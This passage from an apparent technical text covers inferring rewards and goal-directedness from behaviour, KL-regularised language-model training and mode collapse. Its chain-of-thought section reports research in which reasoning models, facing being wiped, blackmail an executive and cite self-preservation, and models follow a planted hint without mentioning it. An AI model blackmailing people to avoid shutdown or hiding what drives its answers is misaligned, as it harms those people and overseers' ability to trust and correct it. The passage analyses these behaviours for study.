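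A trained network can differ from the ideal soft-optimal policy even if the analyst knows the exact reward it trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' toy problem, described earlier, the exact policy goes to the bad state about 57% of the time, while the trained agent almost always ended there. If the agent's action probabilities are available, the analyst can compare them directly with the ideal ones:

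$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{agent}}\,\|\,p_{\text{soft}})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{soft}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

The transition probabilities cancel, so this also works with random dynamics. If the divergence is large, the analyst should base the explanation on the trained policy's own probabilities and not present the assumed reward as the reason for them.

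For people, we have to fit the temperature to some observed trips and test the predictions on others. The fitted temperature of 0.40 predicts that, of 100 new travellers, 80 will go through A and 6.7 will use each corridor from B. If the actual counts are 78 through A and 12, 6 and 4 through the corridors, the chi-square statistic (the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its predicted count) is 5.5 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. The model passes, but only because the sample is small. The same proportions in 1,000 trips would give a statistic of 55 and clearly show that travellers prefer the first corridor.

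On a real road network, hardly any complete route occurs twice, so it is better to compare the frequencies of groups of routes or of turns at each junction. A high average log probability on new trips is not enough, because it can't show whether travellers prefer one of several equally good corridors.

Even if the soft-optimal model fits the data perfectly, the travellers might be acting from habit, because a fixed rule of going from S to A 80% of the time fits as well as any goal. Changing the environment can separate the two explanations. If the cost of the corridor from A rises from 2 to 3, all four paths become equally good, and the soft-optimal model predicts that the share of travellers going through A will fall from 80% to 25%. With a fixed habit, the share would stay at 80%.

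Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with habits using Bayes' rule. They observe an object moving on a grid with four coloured balloons. The "agent" model assumes that it is heading for one of the balloons and takes a best action most of the time, with random errors. The "device" model assumes that it reacts to the cell in front of it and its own last move, without any goal. Each model averages over many versions of itself, so neither gets to pick its best version after seeing the data. Lower numbers in this table mean a better fit:

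| Observed movement | −log probability, device | −log probability, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The object that goes straight to a balloon is about 940 times as likely under the agent model, if both models start out equally probable. The object that takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counts as an agent, because it reaches a balloon that is hard to get to by accident.

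For the random movement, the device model wins the two-model comparison with a probability of 92%, but choosing uniformly among four directions would fit better than either model, with a −log probability of 138.6. An analyst should therefore include a purely random model in the comparison.

A poor score for the agent model can also mean that it assumes the wrong goals. In another run, the object moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent model with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, far worse than the device model's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent model's score improved to 30.3.

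Their agent model uses random errors, so it isn't soft-optimal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure based directly on the soft-optimal policy. Write β = 1/α, let π_β be the soft-optimal policy for an assumed reward, and let n be the number of actions. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness of an observed policy π is

$$\text{MEG}(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac1n\big)\Big]$$

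The score measures how much better the best-fitting soft-optimal policy predicts the actions than random choice does. It is never negative, because β = 0 gives the random policy. To compute it, we adjust β until the expected reward of π_β matches the observed average, as when fitting a temperature to observed trips. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the score, because the fitted β changes to compensate.

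In the simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores log 2, or 0.69 nats. Over 100 choices, the evidence from the first mouse adds up to 19 nats, or odds of more than 100 million to one against random movement. But this is not evidence against habit, because a mouse that follows the smell by reflex could make the same choices.

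MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. An analyst therefore has to check the sign of β as well as the score to know whether the agent pursues the assumed reward.

Experiments on CliffWorld, a windy grid with a goal next to a cliff, show that a low score can be misleading. The optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. When the agent took a random action 10% of the time, the score fell to 2.4, although the agent was still pursuing the same reward. This is probably because a soft-optimal policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, such as stepping off the cliff, much less often than harmless ones, whereas this agent made both equally often. A search with a neural network for any reward that would predict the same agent's behaviour found one that scored 26.1. So the agent was clearly far from random, but a soft-optimal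 policy for the true reward described it badly.

If we search over rewards that can depend on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can reward whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting the reward to chosen variables, such as the agent's position. The score then depends on that choice, and it can be low because the analyst left out the variable the agent optimises.

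Later work addresses some of these gaps. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities, so that an agent isn't rated less goal-directed just because it lacks skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to the environment with tests of the information inside the network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure is possible. The results above support a weaker version of this claim, since the score depends on which goals, habits and kinds of error the analyst considered. The analyst should list these when reporting that a goal explains the behaviour.

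### Whether another reward explains the same behaviour

The assumed reward is never the only one that fits, as noted earlier, and van der Laan and colleagues give the exact form of the others. With the temperature and discount factor fixed, a reward r′ produces the same policy as r if and only if

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+c(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$$

for some function c of the state. The agent collects c(s) when it leaves a state, but it has already paid for this on the way in. In an undiscounted problem that ends at a goal, set c to zero at the goal. The extra terms then cancel along each trajectory, and every return from the start rises by the same amount, c(s₀).

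In the four-path example, let c(A) = 10 and c = 0 elsewhere. The reward for moving to A falls from −2 to −12, and the reward for the corridor from A rises from −2 to +8. The path through A still has a return of −4, so a soft-optimal traveller behaves exactly as before. But someone explaining the path from these rewards would now say that the traveller strongly dislikes the road to A and strongly likes the corridor after it.

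The choice of reward also affects predictions. Suppose a flood diverts to B half of the travellers who set out for A. With the original rewards at α = 1, 49% of travellers still set out for A. With the alternative rewards, only 0.6% do, because setting out incurs a penalty of 12 with only an even chance of receiving the reward of 8. No amount of data from before the flood could show which prediction is right.

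Other predictions don't depend on c. If the city closes one of the three corridors from B, the predicted probability of going through A rises from 0.475 to 0.576 under both rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that the predicted response to removing options stays the same, provided the transitions and the discount factor don't change. Differences in expected return between two policies also stay the same under these conditions.

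| Part of the explanation | Same for every reward that fits? |
|---|---|
| The most likely path, its probability and the odds against others | Yes |
| The difference in return between two paths with the same start and goal, in units of α | Yes |
| The effect of closing a road | Yes |
| The reward for one particular step | No |
| The effect of changing where a road leads | Not in general |
| The effect of making the agent more or less patient | Not in general |

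The analyst needs outside information to say more. The usual method, normalisation, fixes the reward of one action in each state, for example by giving inaction a reward of zero. Van der Laan and colleagues extend this to fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. Either rule picks out a single reward function, but it is the true one only if the agent's actual reward satisfies the rule. If the analyst sets the reference action's reward to zero in every state only for convenience, the answer is precise but no better justified than before. But if the analyst knows that the reward for taking the corridor from A is −2, c(A) must be zero, which rules out the alternative above.

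Restricting the reward to measurable features can help in the same way. If the reward must be a fixed penalty per minute plus a fixed penalty per unit of toll, nobody can make one road more attractive without changing the rewards of all the others. This restriction can also be wrong, and the earlier test on new trips may reveal that.

Without outside information, the analyst can recompute the explanation with several rewards that fit equally well and keep only the statements that hold for all of them. For the traveller at α = 1, the analyst could still say that the path through A is 2.7 times as likely as any other and that its return is higher by 1, but not that the traveller takes it because the last corridor is pleasant.

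## Applying the method to language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, an action is the next token, and a trajectory is a whole response. The dynamics are deterministic because choosing a token adds it to the text, and there is normally no discounting. The trajectory formula therefore applies to responses, provided the model is soft-optimal for a known reward.

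### Logits as soft values

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander et al., 2025) shows that the logits are soft Q-values for some reward, at a temperature of 1. The reward for a token is its logit minus the soft value of the text the token leads to. For the token that ends the response, the reward is the logit itself.

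Since every policy fits some reward, this result can't show what a particular model is optimizing for. Explaining the model's behavior requires a reward from another source, usually the one developers used in training.

Text generation avoids two of the earlier complications. A response only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state and loops can't make the soft values infinite. Only one trajectory leads to each response, whereas an agent can assemble the same molecule in several orders. But many differently worded responses can give the same answer, so the number of wordings still affects how often the model gives that answer.

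Computing logits from rewards is much harder than computing rewards from logits, because the first token's exact logit depends on every possible continuation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token responses, so a network has to approximate the logits. Blondel and colleagues prove that the divergence between the network's distribution and the ideal one is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum length. With 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, this bound is 20 nats, too loose to guarantee much. Their experiments used only tiny synthetic models, for which they could compute the partition function exactly.

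### Reward with a reference model

An ordinary entropy bonus would work badly for text. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. If one good response had a reward 1 higher than all the others, it would have at least half the probability only at temperatures below about 0.0009. Developers therefore start from a model that already produces fluent text, called the reference model, and penalise departures from it.

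They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the log of how much more probable the new model makes each response than the reference model does:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y is a response. Training then maximises

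$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient β is in reward units and plays the role of the temperature α. (In the earlier measure of goal-directedness, β meant 1/α.)

To find the optimum, move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is a set of weights. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a probability distribution:

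$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π*), so π* is optimal for the same reason the softmax is optimal with an ordinary entropy bonus.

The same policy has a token-by-token form, which Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, give for reinforcement learning in general. With the coefficient written in,

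$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A uniform reference policy gives the ordinary entropy bonus up to a constant. For text, the difference is constant only if all responses have the same length, because a uniform reference over 100,000 tokens subtracts log 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, for every token written. An ordinary entropy bonus lacks this deduction, so it favours long responses.

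### How the reference model changes the most likely response

Suppose the reference model gives one response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1e² (≈ 0.739), so the second response has probability of about 0.45.

| Coefficient | Probability of the better response, with the reference model | With an ordinary entropy bonus |
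|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

With the ordinary bonus, the better response is the most likely at every temperature, as it always is in deterministic, undiscounted problems. With the reference model, it is the most likely only when β is below 1/ln 9, or about 0.455. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general condition for two responses to be equally likely:

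$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\big]$$

An explanation that compares two responses should therefore report the contributions of the reference model and the reward separately. At β = 0.5, the reference model adds 2.2 to the log odds of the first response, and the reward subtracts 2. The first response is the most likely, despite its lower reward, because the reference model gives it a higher probability.

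If both responses had the same reward, the first would stay nine times as likely as the second at every β. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where a program typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Lowering β then makes wrong answers rarer but never makes an unusual correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

### How close training comes to the optimum

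In small problems, training can come close to the soft-optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a policy that chose among 100 options, with one probability for each. Their condition predicted that the most likely option would change at β ≈ 0.132, and in the experiment it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

The optimum itself can have very little variety. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, at the commonly used value β = 0.001, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A model's concentration on a few of many good responses is usually called *mode collapse*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every action a non-zero probability if the reference policy does. The proof is correct,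 but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

However, the optimum doesn't account for all the observed collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded it equally for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. With equal rewards, the optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that settles on 2 even reverses the original preference, so something in the training process must have amplified small differences.

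*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-return objective. It argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and needs careful tuning to do so. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare good outcomes get more reinforcement. GX-Chen and colleagues also cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues, which finds that a policy gradient step lowers entropy when the actions that do better than average are already likely under the policy. This could explain the two-number result. If the model happens to produce more 1s in a batch, training reinforces 1 more often, and a small β does little to restore the balance.

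GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the rewards of good responses to cancel the reference model's preferences. With it, many runs of the two-number task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. Their test on open-ended questions gives weaker evidence that ordinary training causes collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts:

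| Model | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety of meaning | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 | 0.413 |
| GRPO | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.497 |
| RLOO | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.514 |
| Corrected rewards | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 | 0.543 |
| Corrected rewards, forward KL | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 | 0.568 |

Ordinary training reduced the variety of meaning, increased the variety of wording, and hardly changed the number of distinct answers. Whether a model has "collapsed" can therefore depend on which of these the researcher measures.

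The last row uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the new model's. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may estimate this divergence by accident. The optimal policy under forward KL is β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add to one. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, this gives the better response a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.45, so the choice of divergence changes which response is most likely. An analyst therefore has to know which divergence the training code computes as well as the value of β.

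Another approach trains the model to match a target distribution directly. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a second network to estimate log Z and minimise the squared error in the optimum formula. Their β, which they set to 15, multiplies the reward and so corresponds to 1/β here. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks with 16 attempts per problem. They report an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, and more varied solutions.

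These results support the training method, but they don't show that the model reached the optimum for its original reward. Zhu and colleagues divide the log probabilities in their loss by the length of the response, because long responses otherwise made training unstable. Their loss is zero when

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=|y|\,\big(15\,\hat r(x,y)-\log Z\big)$$

where |y| is the length in tokens and r̂ is the normalised reward. Between two responses of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 1 in r̂ therefore changes the log odds by 15,000 instead of 15. The normalisation also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. The gap between right and wrong answers is then about 3 when one attempt in eight succeeds, but only about 2 when half do, so the effective coefficient varies with the difficulty of the problem.

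Anyone with access to both models and the reward can test the standard formula. For an optimal policy, the quantity

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

equals β log Z(x), so it is the same for every response to a given prompt. If it varies widely among sampled responses, the model hasn't reached the optimum.

We should expect variation partly because training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If an excellent response has a probability of 0.1%, eight attempts at a prompt have less than a 1% chance of including it. The optimal policy may give this response most of the probability even if the model never produced it during training.

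### Why the most likely response is a poor summary

Searching for the most likely text can produce bad output, as research on machine translation showed early on. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find a translation model's most likely output for each sentence in a standard English–German test set. For more than half the sentences, that output was empty. Beam search had hidden this problem because it usually failed to find the most likely translation.

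An empty translation can be more likely than a good one because a sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a good translation has 30 tokens, each with probability 0.8. Its total probability is about 0.12%. If the model ends its response immediately 0.2% of the time, the empty translation is more likely, although a user would see it only about once in 500 attempts. The rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of other translations.

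In 2020, Eikema and Aziz argued that faults in machine translations came largely from searching for the single most likely translation, not from the models. They found that random samples from the models matched many statistics of real translations well, while the output of beam search deviated from them. Even the most likely translations had so little probability that Eikema and Aziz considered the choice of the top one essentially arbitrary.

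Training with a reward can make the empty response much less likely. If a good translation's reward is 1 higher than the empty response's, then at β = 0.1 training multiplies the translation's odds relative to the empty response by about 22,000. But among translations with the same reward, the most likely is still the one the reference model preferred. The most likely response may also give a less common answer, if that answer has one standard wording while the usual answer has thousands.

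### Resampling chains of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same prompt can produce many different chains, so a single chain may not explain the answer on its own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested which steps matter by cutting a chain at a chosen sentence and having the model write new continuations.

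In Macar and colleagues' main test, a model working as a company's assistant reads that an executive plans to wipe it and finds evidence that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. They then compared the outcomes when a sentence was present with the outcomes when the model wrote something with a different meaning instead.

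Replacing a sentence isn't enough to remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. A further measurement therefore used continuations in which the idea never returned. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of replacement, and removing them changed the outcome distribution by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes are about equally likely, this is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

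The resampling results are evidence against the explanation that the model blackmailed the executive to survive. A reader of one chain might have accepted that explanation, because the model had written that its survival came first. Macar and colleagues don't treat the results as proof, because their test examines only the text, and a motive could influence the model without appearing there. They also studied few scenarios.

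The effect of changing a chain also depends on how the analyst changes it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences with various meanings, such as doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or contexts, had little effect on the final outcome. Sentences with the intended meaning had larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail altogether. Since the state is the exact text so far, two sentences with similar meanings lead to different states, and the model may ignore or correct one that doesn't fit.

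In some cases no single step explains the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, so presenting one sentence as decisive would have been misleading.

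### What to inspect instead

For most questions about a model's behaviour, the best starting point is the frequencies of its outcomes, which the analyst can estimate by sampling and grouping responses, as with routes. The sampling settings have to match those in actual use. Macar and colleagues, for example, set top-p to 0.95, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least 95%. A response that needs a token outside this set can never appear, even if the unrestricted model gives it a positive probability.

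An analyst can find where an outcome becomes likely by resampling from successive points in a response. If the model refuses a request in 20% of continuations sampled before a sentence and 70% of those sampled after it, that sentence is a branch point, and the alternatives the model might have written there are worth showing. A sentence that correlates strongly with the outcome may not be a branch point. In a study of how a model judged job applications, Macar and colleagues found that "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect, because the earlier text had settled the decision.

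The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence for 20 chains of 50 sentences each takes 100,000 continuations. For the job applications, Macar and colleagues reduced the computation by resampling only once from each sentence. They generated 500 chains for each version of an application and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. This shows which kinds of statement tend to matter, but it can't give a reliable estimate for a single chain.

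Rare responses need a separate search. If 1,000 samples contain no harmful response, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. When harmful responses usually begin in a recognisable way, sampling continuations of those beginnings is more efficient. If 1% of responses begin with a plan to deceive the user and 30% of those carry it out, 1,000 ordinary samples will contain about three harmful responses, while 1,000 continuations will contain about 300. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall frequency of 0.3%. The beginnings should come from the model's own samples, because the model may continue handwritten ones differently.

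Comparing the trained model with the reference model can show which rare responses training has made more common. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to about 1% if its reward is 0.92 higher than every other response's, and to 99.8% if it is 2 higher. A mistake in the reward can therefore turn a response that nobody saw before training into the model's usual behaviour. Sorting sampled responses by log(π/π_ref) puts those that training has promoted most at the top, even if none of them is the most likely response.
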